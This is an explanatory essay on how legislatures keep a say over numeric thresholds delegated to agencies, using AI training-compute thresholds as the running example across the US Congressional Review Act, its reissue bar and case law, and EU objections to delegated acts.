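# Legislative vetoes over technical thresholds set by experts and agencies

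## How lawmakers delegate a number and keep a say over it

A legislative veto is a power by which elected members reject a rule that someone else has made on their authority. That authority comes from a *parent law*, an act in which a parliament or congress states a policy and empowers a minister, an agency or a commission to make further rules. Those rules often set numbers, such as how much of a chemical workers may breathe, how many users make a website a regulated platform, or how much computing power subjects an artificial intelligence (AI) model to special duties. A *delegated threshold* is a number or test that decides whom the law regulates and that someone other than the legislature sets or changes.

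According to the Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from a British research body that studies Parliament, secondary rules make up most of the UK's general public law. They usually take the form of a *statutory instrument*, which a minister signs. The parent law fixes who may use the power, what the rules may or must do, and what scrutiny they must undergo. A minister who goes beyond those terms risks defeat in court. Legislators can therefore control a number when they write the power, and often again when somebody uses it.

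### Why legislatures give numbers away

Lawmakers usually delegate a number because they lack the time and knowledge to set it themselves. A chamber that had to pass an act for every fee, dose and limit would have little time for anything else, and few of its members are toxicologists or engineers. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* (2018) includes a list by David Lidington, then Leader of the House of Commons, of suitable uses for delegated powers: details that need frequent updating, figures that change with inflation, technical matters that nobody can know when the act passes, and small adjustments in a novel field where ministers want to learn from practice. Nearly every item on the list applies to a threshold for AI.

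The committee accepted the list but doubted that ministers kept to it. Its members thought ministers increasingly put powers into bills because Parliament would tolerate them, whatever the principle. The Bar Council of England and Wales told the same inquiry that it is hard to draw a general line between policy and implementation. This is especially hard for thresholds, because changing a number by a factor of ten can exempt most of an industry without changing the wording of the duty.

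A lack of expertise doesn't fully explain why Congress delegates, because it could hire more experts of its own. *Delegating for Trust*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, treats Congress's failure to do so as one of the old puzzles of delegation. The article argues that agencies work under procedures that make their reasoning visible and therefore easier to believe. Another explanation is that legislators delegate to escape blame, so that they can take credit for promising safety while an agency announces the number that costs somebody money. That motive is hard to document because nobody admits to it. If it is real, a member who delegated to avoid a hard vote has little reason to seek that vote later through a veto.

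Constitutional limits on letting an agency set a number are fairly loose. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a scheme under which an agency collects contributions from telecommunications companies, and rejected the argument that Congress had to set a numeric cap or fixed rate itself. Congress must still make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, 2016), a parent law may delegate only "non-essential elements" to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The article has no test for whether a threshold is essential.

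### What a threshold does, and why it ages

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of a measured quantity gets more scrutiny. Thresholds are attractive because companies can work out in advance which side they are on, and the regulator need not prove danger case by case. But the number is only a proxy for whatever lawmakers worry about.

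In AI law, the threshold is most often set on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the rate at which they are performed. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Two thresholds recur. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a one followed by 25 zeros, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶, ten times as much. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations every second without pause would take about 317 years to reach 10²⁵, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

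Developers can calculate a model's training compute from the number of chips, their speed, how fully they were used and for how long, or estimate it from the size of the model and its training data. For ordinary language models, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure.

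Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why regulators chose training compute as the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tends to rise with both a model's abilities and its cost. They infer that the drafters of the AI Act picked 10²⁵ to catch the most advanced models of the day. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵.

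Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about eighteen months. Negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply twenty months later. By about then, Epoch AI had counted 33 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's middle projection is around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though its 2030 figures range from 61 in the cautious scenario to 528 in the aggressive one.

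There are reasons to lower the compute threshold as well as to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Another is the growing use of compute after training, when a system samples many answers or reasons at length before replying. *Beyond Training (2026)* gives an illustration in which an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a system that answers in one pass takes only 10²⁴ in a system that uses more compute when answering. The EU and US thresholds both left out compute used after training. Reasons to raise the threshold are that a regulator has limited staff and that society may learn to live with abilities that once looked dangerous.

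Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, because they want it to single out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Someone who wanted to catch every model above a given level of ability would use the same evidence to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues concede that questions such as which models to capture are difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective. That is the best reason for elected members to want a say in what looks like an engineering figure.

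A formula could partly automate updates to a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count (2025)* estimates that a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest existing model would catch a fairly steady 15 or so models a year, while between 103 and 306 models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Someone would still have to choose how far below the largest model to set the threshold. The AI Act allows updates but has no automatic formula, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* notes, so its threshold changes only when an official with delegated power changes it.

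### Ways of keeping a say

The most common check is a *disapproval veto*, which lets the legislature reject a rule that otherwise stands. In the United States, Congress can cancel agency rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. In the EU, the directly elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers can each object to a *delegated act*, a measure the Commission uses to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. In the UK, either House can annul an instrument under the negative procedure, usually within 40 days.

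Under an *approval requirement*, a rule has no effect, or lapses, unless the legislature votes for it. In the UK's affirmative procedure, a minister lays a draft before Parliament and cannot sign it until Parliament has approved it. In an urgent variant, the rule takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it, normally within 28 or 40 days. *Secondary legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the coronavirus lockdown regulations as an example.

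Legislators can also revoke the delegated power. The Council of the EU explains that the EU's Parliament and Council may each do so at any time, even before the Commission has used the power. However, under the chapter *Delegated acts and implementing acts* of the EU's data protection regulation, delegated acts already in force remain valid after the power is revoked. A legislature that revoked a power on such terms because it disliked a threshold would keep the threshold and lose the usual means of updating it.

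An expiry date works without anyone having to object. Lawmakers can attach it to the power, so that the agency must come back for a new mandate, or to the rule, so that the number itself lapses on a fixed day. Expiry of the rule is appealing for a figure such as a training compute threshold, which goes out of date quickly. If only the power expires, the old number stays in force and nobody can revise it without a new law.

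Members can rarely amend the number under any of these procedures. Parliament cannot amend statutory instruments, with very few exceptions, and the 1996 Act prescribes the wording of the resolution Congress votes on. So a member who thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ is too low and 10²⁶ is too high cannot vote for 3 × 10²⁵.

### The default outcome

The *default outcome* is what happens to a proposed rule if the legislature does not act. Suppose an agency proposes to raise a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the legislature does not vote because it is busy, divided or uninterested. The threshold rises to 10²⁶ under a disapproval veto but stays at 10²⁵ under an approval requirement. With the same members holding the same opinions, whether dozens of companies are regulated may depend on which procedure was written into the parent law years before.

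What happens when a legislature does nothing usually matters more than its formal right to vote, because time is scarce and legislatures normally don't act on technical rules. In the House of Commons any member may table a motion to annul an instrument, but the government need not find time to debate it, so the right can lapse without a vote. If the instrument instead needs Parliament's approval, the minister has to secure the debate. *A critical review of the Online Safety Bill* complains that scrutiny becomes the exception for the codes of practice that the British regulator Ofcom was to write for internet companies, since Parliament consents unless its members propose and pass a rejection.

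The default matters less when a government has a secure majority, because it will generally win the vote under either procedure. An approval debate that nobody attends also gives Parliament little control. The House of Lords Constitution Committee warned that Parliament does little more than rubber-stamp instruments when it cannot amend them and ministers run no real risk of defeat, and this warning applies to both British procedures.

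How hard it is to overturn a number depends on how many people must agree. A US veto normally needs both chambers and the president, whose administration may have written the rule. In the EU, one institution is enough, but the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just those voting, so each absence makes the Commission's number harder to block. In the UK, either House can annul an instrument on its own.

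Even when the legislature can veto a new number, the power to change it generally stays with the agency, minister or commission that proposed it, unless the legislature passes a new law. Rejecting an increase from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would ordinarily leave 10²⁵ in place, even if it was badly outdated, while rejecting the first number ever proposed under a parent law might leave no threshold at all. British ministers can lay a revised instrument after a defeat. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026), the law treats a disapproved rule as though it had never taken effect, and a *reissue bar* forbids the agency to bring it back in "substantially the same" form without new authority from Congress.

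| Procedure | Default outcome if the legislature does nothing | Who must agree to a veto |
|---|---|---|
| US: Congressional Review Act | The rule stands | Both chambers and the president, or both chambers overriding the president |
| EU: objection to a delegated act | The act enters into force once the objection period ends | Either the Parliament (a majority of all members) or the Council (a qualified majority) |
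| UK: negative procedure | The instrument stands | Either House |
| UK: affirmative procedure | The minister cannot make the instrument; in the urgent variant it lapses | Either House, by withholding approval (the Commons alone on financial matters) |

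## The United States: cancelling a rule under the Congressional Review Act

### Why both chambers and the president must agree

Before 1983 Congress had a simpler way to control the decisions it delegated. The law that delegated a decision could let one chamber, or both together, cancel it without the president. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a deportation. Jagdish Rai Chadha, born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge, using a power the law gave to the attorney general, let him remain because deportation would cause extreme hardship. In December 1975 the House of Representatives passed a resolution reversing that decision for Chadha and five other people. The Senate didn't vote on the resolution, and the president never received it.

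The Court ruled 7–2 that the House's veto was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the resolution changed the legal rights of people outside Congress and was therefore legislation, whatever the parent law called it. Under the Constitution, legislation takes effect only if both chambers pass the same text and the president then signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Two weeks later the Court affirmed lower-court judgments that applied the same reasoning to agency rules, including one against a veto that required votes in both chambers but bypassed the president.

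Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that the ruling would invalidate. He also objected that an agency can bind millions of people without a vote in either chamber, yet the ruling required a full act of Congress to stop it. Burger answered that an agency works within limits set by an earlier act, and that courts can enforce those limits. Burger's view prevailed, so in practice Congress would need the signature of a president whose own appointees had usually written the rule it wanted to stop.

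Thirteen years after *Chadha*, Congress passed a general replacement for the legislative veto, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 (now 5 U.S.C. §§ 801–808). The Act meets the *Chadha* test by requiring every veto to be enacted as a law.

### From submission to cancellation

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. A "major" rule must then wait 60 days, according to *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026), a paper from Harvard's environmental law programme. Major rules include any that are likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Other rules can take effect on their normal date, so Congress often votes on a number that companies already follow.

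The Act borrows its broad definition of "rule" from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies work. The definition covers guidance and policy notices as well as formal regulations. The Act excludes rules on internal management, procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders, and rules of "particular applicability", which address one named party's specific circumstances. A training compute threshold for all AI developers would clearly be a rule. An order imposing special duties on one named developer probably would not, so an agency could avoid the veto by regulating companies individually by name.

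Once a rule is submitted to Congress, members have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, and the Senate has 60 of its working days to use a fast-track procedure. Both periods are much longer than two calendar months. For the Congress that ended in January 2025, the last 60 days counted this way began on 16 August 2024.

If a session ends before the 60 days are up, the Act treats the rule as though it had arrived again on the fifteenth working day of the next session, and a full new period begins. This carry-over, called the "lookback", also applies between the two sessions of one Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* (2026) estimated that rules submitted from that date would get a second period in 2026. The lookback matters most after an election, when a new Congress and a new president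 can review the rules the old administration issued in its last months.

The Act provides a fast track in the Senate because most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and a hostile committee can block them before they reach the floor. Under the Act, 30 senators can sign a petition to remove a resolution from its committee after 20 days. Debate lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority can pass the resolution. The House has no equivalent procedure and little need for one, since its majority controls what comes to the floor.

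The statute sets the wording of the resolution. Members fill in the name of the agency and the title of the rule, and the rest declares that Congress disapproves the rule and that it shall have "no force or effect". Amendments are out of order, so Congress cannot use the resolution to remove one number from a long rule without cancelling all its other provisions. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority, but members who want a different figure must pass an ordinary law, which usually takes 60 votes there.

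The president then signs the resolution or vetoes it. Once it becomes law, the rule is treated as if it had never taken effect. If an agency raises a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in January and Congress cancels the increase in May, the legal threshold is treated as having been 10²⁵ all along. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March, and filed nothing because the new rule exempted it, was therefore above the threshold. The Act has no provision for that developer, though a court would probably be reluctant to penalize it for following the rule in force at the time.

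If Congress does nothing, section 801(g) forbids courts and agencies to infer anything about its intent, so an agency whose threshold survives the 60 days cannot argue in court that Congress approved it. Section 805 also bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act. Hart-Curran reports that appeals courts have relied on that clause to reject complaints that an agency never submitted a rule. Two appeals courts have held that they can still hear constitutional challenges, and both upheld the Act.

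### Who has used it

Congress passed 60 resolutions of disapproval in the thirty years to April 2026. Presidents signed 43 of them and vetoed 17, according to Senator Kevin Cramer's essay *The Congressional Review Act* in the Harvard Journal on Legislation. Congress has never overridden one of those vetoes.

| President | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
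| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term (to April 2026) | 23 | 0 |

Republican presidents signed 40 of the 43 resolutions. Nearly all the signed resolutions cancelled rules issued under a previous president of the other party. A partial exception cancelled a consumer finance rule issued in Trump's first year, when an Obama appointee still ran the bureau that wrote it.

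The first rule cancelled under the Act set the pattern for later ones. It was an ergonomics rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished in November 2000, a week after the presidential election. The rule required employers to track repetitive-strain injuries, teach workers about them and redesign jobs that caused them. Business groups had fought it for years. Republicans then took control of the presidency and both chambers, and in March 2001 Bush signed a resolution cancelling it. No other rule was cancelled under the Act for the next sixteen years. Obama vetoed all five resolutions that Congress sent him.

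Sixteen disapprovals followed in 2017 and 2018 and three in 2021, when Democrats first used the Act successfully. In 2025 there were 22. In *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jack Jones and Richard Revesz classed 18 of the 22 cancelled rules as environmental, including six from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), six from the Bureau of Land Management and four from the Department of Energy. One of the other four set a threshold for federal supervision of payment apps.

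Even in 2025, Congress cancelled only a small share of the rules it could have. Agencies issued more than 100 major rules without a court-approved deadline in the final months of the Biden administration, when the next Congress could still cancel them. By Jones and Revesz's count, Congress disapproved two of these. Agencies had also rushed to issue their most important rules before that period began. Several of the rules Congress disapproved in 2025 were minor, including one on motor vehicles in a single national park.

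The best-known disapproval of 2026 concerned the Boundary Waters, a wilderness of lakes in northern Minnesota. The Biden administration had issued a moratorium on mining in the surrounding Superior National Forest, and Congress voted to cancel it. The bill-tracking site LegiList (2026) records that senators agreed to take up the resolution by 51 votes to 49 and passed it by 50 to 49 on 16 April. An ordinary bill would usually have needed 60 votes to end debate. Trump signed the resolution on 27 April.

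DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws enacted by mid-October 2026. Max Sarinsky, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (2026), puts the share of disapproval resolutions among that Congress's laws at nearly 20%. That works out at 23 or 24 resolutions, which leaves room for at most one more after the Boundary Waters resolution. Even so, it is remarkable that almost a fifth of the few laws this Congress has passed cancel an agency's decision.

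The minority party also uses the Act to make the majority vote in public on rules it would rather not discuss, since 30 senators can force a resolution out of committee. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Blocks Bid to Revive Automatic Work Permit Extensions* (2026) describes an attempt to overturn a Trump administration rule that ended automatic extensions of work permits. The Senate declined by 47 votes to 50 to take up the resolution. In June a Democratic resolution against new limits on immigration appeals failed by 46 to 48, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Blocks Move to Change Trump Immigration Review Board Rule* (2026). Trump would almost certainly have vetoed either one, but senators had to go on record, which provides modest accountability without hindering the agency.

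### New targets in 2025 and 2026

Thirteen of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 followed the usual route, in which an agency submits a rule late in one Congress and the next Congress cancels it.

Three of those nine concerned California's vehicle standards. The Clean Air Act sets national limits on vehicle emissions but lets California adopt stricter ones if the EPA grants a waiver. The Biden administration granted waivers for a rising quota of zero-emission trucks, a zero-emission target for new cars by the 2035 model year, and tighter limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles. The EPA had never treated such waivers as rules, and in 2023 the GAO agreed that they were not. The GAO added that the waivers would be exempt even if they were rules, because each dealt with one state's request.

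In February 2025 the EPA, now under Trump, submitted the three waivers to Congress anyway. The GAO repeated its opinion, and the Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, told senators that the fast track did not apply. Republicans went ahead, and an opponent's speech in the Congressional Record (2025) described beforehand how they would do it. Although the Act waives all points of order once a committee has lost control of a resolution, the majority would raise a new one, expect the parliamentarian to rule against it, and overturn that ruling by simple majority. Congress passed all three resolutions and Trump signed them. California and other states have sued, arguing that Congress cancelled a state's rules rather than a federal agency's. The district court had not ruled by February 2026.

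The other six involved old documents that agencies had never submitted. The 60 days run from submission, so, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) points out, they never start for an unsubmitted action and cannot run out. A member of Congress can ask the GAO whether the action was a rule. If the GAO says it was, the 60 days start when its opinion appears in the Congressional Record, however old the action is.

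Republicans used this method in 2025 against land-use plans that the Bureau of Land Management writes for large areas of federal land and may keep for decades; a 2025 plan for North Dakota, for example, replaced one from 1988. The Department of the Interior objected that neither it nor the courts had ever regarded the plans as rules. Hart-Curran counts four disapproved plans, while Jones and Revesz count six. Hart-Curran classes at least one related document separately, as a record of decision. The oldest disapproved plan dated from 2022. The Boundary Waters moratorium was more than three years old when Congress cancelled it.

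The same method has now been used on an AI rule. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced AI models. Four months later, under Trump, the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The GAO reviewed the press release in a decision of 12 May 2026, which Senator Elizabeth Warren had printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO held that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, because it suspended every duty in the original, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The planned rescission did not count as a rule because it was not yet final.

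Congress can thus, in principle, veto an agency's decision to stop applying a threshold as well as its decision to set one. Under *Chadha*, however, Trump would have to sign a resolution reversing his own policy, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. No such resolution seems to have passed.

### The argument over the wider use

Cramer defends all this as Congress recovering power it should never have given up. Cramer argues that a century of vague statutes gave agencies authority without accountability, and that people who disliked the result could often do nothing but sue. The essay uses the North Dakota land plan, which Cramer led the campaign against, as a case study. Federal law requires the bureau to manage land for many uses at once, including mining and grazing, but Cramer says the bureau restricted mining and ignored the state's objections. North Dakota's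 governor expected the plan to reduce oil and gas revenue by $34 million a year.

The senator calls the Act a "blunt instrument" and thinks that is part of its value, because a disapproval warns every agency that might try something similar. Cramer also quotes a statement that three senators, two Republicans and a Democrat, entered in the record shortly after the Act passed. They wanted Congress to reclaim some policymaking authority without having to become "a super regulatory agency". A disapproval veto suits that aim because members only have to decide whether the agency's number is tolerable, not what the right number would be.

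Jones and Revesz reply that Congress broke its own statute. The Act covers rules, and the GAO and the parliamentarian both advised that the California waivers were not rules, but a Senate majority overruled them. Jones and Revesz see nothing to stop Congress from cancelling old agency actions as far back as 1996, when the Act began, so companies could quickly lose a decision they have planned around for ten or twenty years. They also note that if land-use plans are rules, every plan the bureau never submitted is open to doubt, including plans that support existing oil and gas leases.

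Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cramer wrote one of the resolutions. Revesz ran the White House office that reviewed Biden's rules, and the article praises that office's work. The critics have the better argument on the California waivers, because a legislature that decides case by case what its statute covers removes the limit the statute was meant to set. The land plans are a harder case, because the GAO found that they met the Act's definition of a rule and the agencies had chosen not to submit them. Agencies can protect future decisions by submitting everything, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center advises. The GAO has asked Congress to define when it has "received" a rule, because agencies often cannot tell.

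Another complaint is that the procedure discards expertise. *Bringing Out the Worst in Congress*, an analysis by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that members can undo years of scientific and legal research without meaningful debate or public participation. Ten hours of Senate debate is a poor way to test a dose-response curve. But how much coal to leave in the ground is only partly a scientific question, and so is which AI models to regulate, as Erben and colleagues conceded about the European threshold. The more serious weakness is that the resolution's wording is fixed, so members cannot vote for a different figure.

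### The reissue bar

Only a law enacted after the disapproval can lift the bar on reissuing a rule; the authority in the parent law isn't enough. The Act does not define "substantially the same". For almost thirty years nobody needed a definition, because agencies mostly avoided subjects on which Congress had disapproved their rules. OSHA, for example, has never issued another general ergonomics standard. Cramer counts only two attempts to replace a disapproved rule and thinks the bar deters agencies in practice, even if its enforceability is in doubt.

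One of the replacements came from the Department of Labor. Congress had disapproved its 2016 rule on when states may drug-test applicants for unemployment benefits. In 2019 the department issued a new version, which it said gave states more flexibility, and Congress let it stand. Hart-Curran reads this as tacit approval. That reading makes political sense but fits badly with section 801(g), which bars courts and agencies from drawing conclusions from Congress's failure to act.

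A court first ruled on the phrase in August 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had adopted an order on the privacy of telecommunications customers, which included rules for reporting data breaches. Congress disapproved the whole order in 2017. The FCC later adopted an order, published in 2024, that dealt only with data breaches. Industry groups asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike it down as a reissue of the 2016 order.

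The judges first held that section 805's ban on judicial review did not prevent them from hearing the case, because the FCC had issued the new order under its ordinary rulemaking powers and not "under" the 1996 Act.

Two of the three judges upheld the order. They compared the entire disapproved rule with the entire new one and found that the two were not substantially the same, because breach reporting was a small part of the 2016 order and the whole of the 2024 order. They reasoned that Congress could have explicitly barred every part of a disapproved rule if it had wanted to, and that under such a bar an agency might lose even harmless provisions such as definitions. They added that the 2024 order would survive a comparison with the 2016 breach section alone, because it covered relay services for people with hearing or speech impairments, gave companies more leeway in how to notify customers,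 and exempted data that an employee had acquired in good faith and not misused.

The third judge dissented, relying on the definition of a rule as "the whole or a part of an agency statement". On that reading, Congress had disapproved each part of the 2016 order, and the agency could not reissue any of them. The judge saw only technical changes in the new version and warned that the majority had shown agencies an obvious way round the Act. On harmless provisions, the judge doubted that procedural clauses would count as rules and added that Congress could always reauthorise anything essential.

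The ruling is no longer in force. The FCC obtained a pause while it reconsidered the order, but on 31 July 2026 a majority of the Sixth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case together. Their order, *Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al* (2026), vacated the panel's decision and put the case back on the docket. The full court heard argument on 21 October. Neenan (2026), in *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*, reported tough questions for both the government and the industry. The court had not published a decision by early December.

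Supporters of the broad reading include the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which describes the Act as giving Congress "the last word" on rulemaking. It accuses the FCC of reissuing the same requirement on the theory that Congress had vacated only the order as a whole. Sarinsky answers that agencies under both parties have compared whole rules, as did the only other appeals court to address the question. Sarinsky also argues that an omnibus rule contains provisions that no member of Congress objected to or perhaps even noticed, so a vote against the rule is weak evidence that Congress objected to each provision.

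OSHA's ergonomics standard of 2000 was the first rule cancelled under the Act. According to an article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq, the panel's reasoning would let OSHA write a new ergonomics standard, provided it differed enough from the 2000 rule as a whole. The full court vacated that reasoning, so OSHA may again be unable to write one.

### A number that needs frequent revision

The two readings lead to opposite results for a threshold inside a large rule. Suppose an agency issues a long AI rule containing a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a method for counting those operations, reporting duties and compulsory outside audits. Congress disapproves the rule because members dislike the audits. On the narrow reading, the agency can reissue the threshold and the counting method in a shorter rule. On the broad reading, Congress has also barred the threshold, and perhaps the counting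 method, even though nobody objected to the threshold. The agency would have to pick a noticeably different figure for no technical reason, or wait for a new law.

The readings don't differ when a rule consists only of a number. An annual update that replaces 10²⁵ with 10²⁶ has one provision, so comparing whole rules is the same as comparing their parts. No court has ruled on how far apart two numbers must be before they stop being substantially the same. The *Ohio Telecom* panel looked for differences in policy and the dissent dismissed technical ones, but a change in a number can be either. Moving from 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exempt very few companies, while moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ could bring in dozens.

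This problem gets worse over time, because the bar has no expiry date and no exception for changed circumstances. Suppose Congress cancels an increase in the threshold to 10²⁶ because it would exempt too many developers. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would use ten times as much compute about eighteen months later. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then cover the same tier of the industry as 10²⁵ did at the time of the vote. An agency that wanted to keep regulating that tier would need to propose 10²⁶, the rule that Congress cancelled.

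A loose test also has a drawback: if any change of figure made a new rule, an agency could respond to a veto by shifting the threshold slightly or requiring another form. Congress would then need the president's agreement to disapprove the rule again, and judging by the record, presidents give it mainly in the first months of a new administration. Most likely, Congress would disapprove a rule under one president and the agency would issue a near-copy under the next president of the other party, who would veto a second disapproval. Under a strict test, the same sequence would end in court, where judges would decide whether a threshold at one power of ten differs in substance from a threshold at another.

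An agency can lawfully reissue a cancelled rule only if a new law authorises it. Such a law is hard to obtain from the current Congress, which by October 2026 had passed the second-fewest laws of any Congress at that stage in four decades, according to DeSilver.

A disapproval can also leave an agency with contradictory orders. In 2022 Congress told the EPA to collect a charge on methane emissions from oil and gas sites and fixed some of the terms in the law itself. In 2025 it disapproved the EPA's rule implementing the charge, then postponed the charge to 2034 without repealing it. The EPA will eventually have to write a rule that satisfies the 2022 law but is not substantially the same as the one Congress disapproved. If a future AI law ordered an agency to set a compute threshold and Congress disapproved the resulting rule, the agency would face the same problem. The more precisely the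 law described the threshold, the fewer figures the agency could lawfully choose.

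## The European Union: objections by Parliament and Council to delegated acts

In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own, without anyone's signature, but the Commission may then propose the same threshold again. The American veto is much harder to pass. It is also much harder for an agency to get around, because the agency cannot reissue substantially the same rule without a new law authorizing it.

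According to Kaeding and Stack, neither Parliament nor the Council could veto the Commission's secondary rules before 2006, and critics cited this as part of the EU's democratic deficit. The first version of the veto, the "regulatory procedure with scrutiny", allowed objections only if the Commission had exceeded its powers, contradicted the parent law, or breached the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality (roughly, leaving to member states what they can do themselves, and going no further than necessary). The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, created delegated acts, to which either body may object for any reason. The old procedure still applies in laws that nobody has updated, and Parliament voted on diesel emission limits under it.

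### What the Commission may decide

The limit on duration is the easiest to meet of the conditions that Article 290 sets for a parent law. For example, a transport-funding law that came before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gave the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts from 1 January 2014 to 31 December 2020.

The ban on delegating essential elements is harder to apply, and the Court has had to interpret it. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court annulled rules on intercepting boats at the EU's sea borders, which the Council had adopted as a supplement to the general border code. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and detain the people on board. The Court held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as weighing conflicting interests, and that serious interference with fundamental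 rights can also require the legislature's involvement. Judges must be able to review on objective grounds whether a provision is essential, so the legislature's own opinion isn't decisive. Chamon (2021) explains in *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers* that the delegation must also be specific.

The choice of a laboratory test can affect an essential element of a directive. An EU directive required energy labels to show buyers how much energy a product consumes in use. In its delegated act on vacuum cleaners, the Commission had laboratories test them with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, sued. In 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the act because testing with an empty container disregarded an essential element of the directive.

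Raising a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP involves weighing the cost of regulation against risks to the public, which sounds like a political choice. A parent law would be safer in court if it stated which kind of model it was meant to cover and left the Commission to adjust the figure to fit that aim. Judges could then check the new figure against the aim. A method of counting operations that missed much of the compute the law was meant to cover might fail for the same reason as the rule that tested vacuum cleaners empty.

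The parent law must also say whether the Commission may amend the law's text or only supplement it. The transport-funding law allowed only supplements, but the Commission wrote its additions into the law's annex. Parliament sued and won in 2016, in one of two judgments that van der Mei discusses in *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission post-Lisbon*. The Commission therefore needs a power to amend if it is to change a figure in the law's text, and the AI Act grants that power for its compute threshold.

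### From draft to entry into force

Under the standard wording, which appears in *Article 97* of the AI Act, the Commission consults experts named by each member state before adopting a delegated act. The experts advise but have no vote. The European Commission (2026) describes the steps it took before amending its rules on auctioning carbon allowances. It published the draft for four weeks from 8 December 2025, received feedback from 33 organisations, and discussed the responses with its climate expert group on 22 January. It also sent the group's papers to Parliament and the Council, so both could see the planned changes before deciding whether to object.

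The Commission then adopts the act and notifies both bodies at the same time, which starts the objection period. Each parent law sets its own period. The AI Act allows three months, and the EU's taxonomy law, which defines what investors may call a sustainable activity, allows four months, plus two more if either body asks. Parliament has resisted a single period for all laws, arguing in a resolution recorded by Parltrack, a site that follows Parliament's files, that the time should depend on the subject's complexity.

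In Parliament, the committee that handled the parent law normally takes the lead. Parliament's original rule on objections also allowed a political group or 40 members to put a motion to the plenary, according to Parltrack. If neither Parliament nor the Council objects in time, the act enters into force.

Parliament can declare early that it won't object to a delegated act if the Commission or an industry wants certainty sooner. In April 2024, for example, the president of the European Parliament announced a committee's recommendation not to oppose a delegated act and gave members 24 hours to disagree. Unless a political group or enough members did so, the recommendation would count as approved without a vote.

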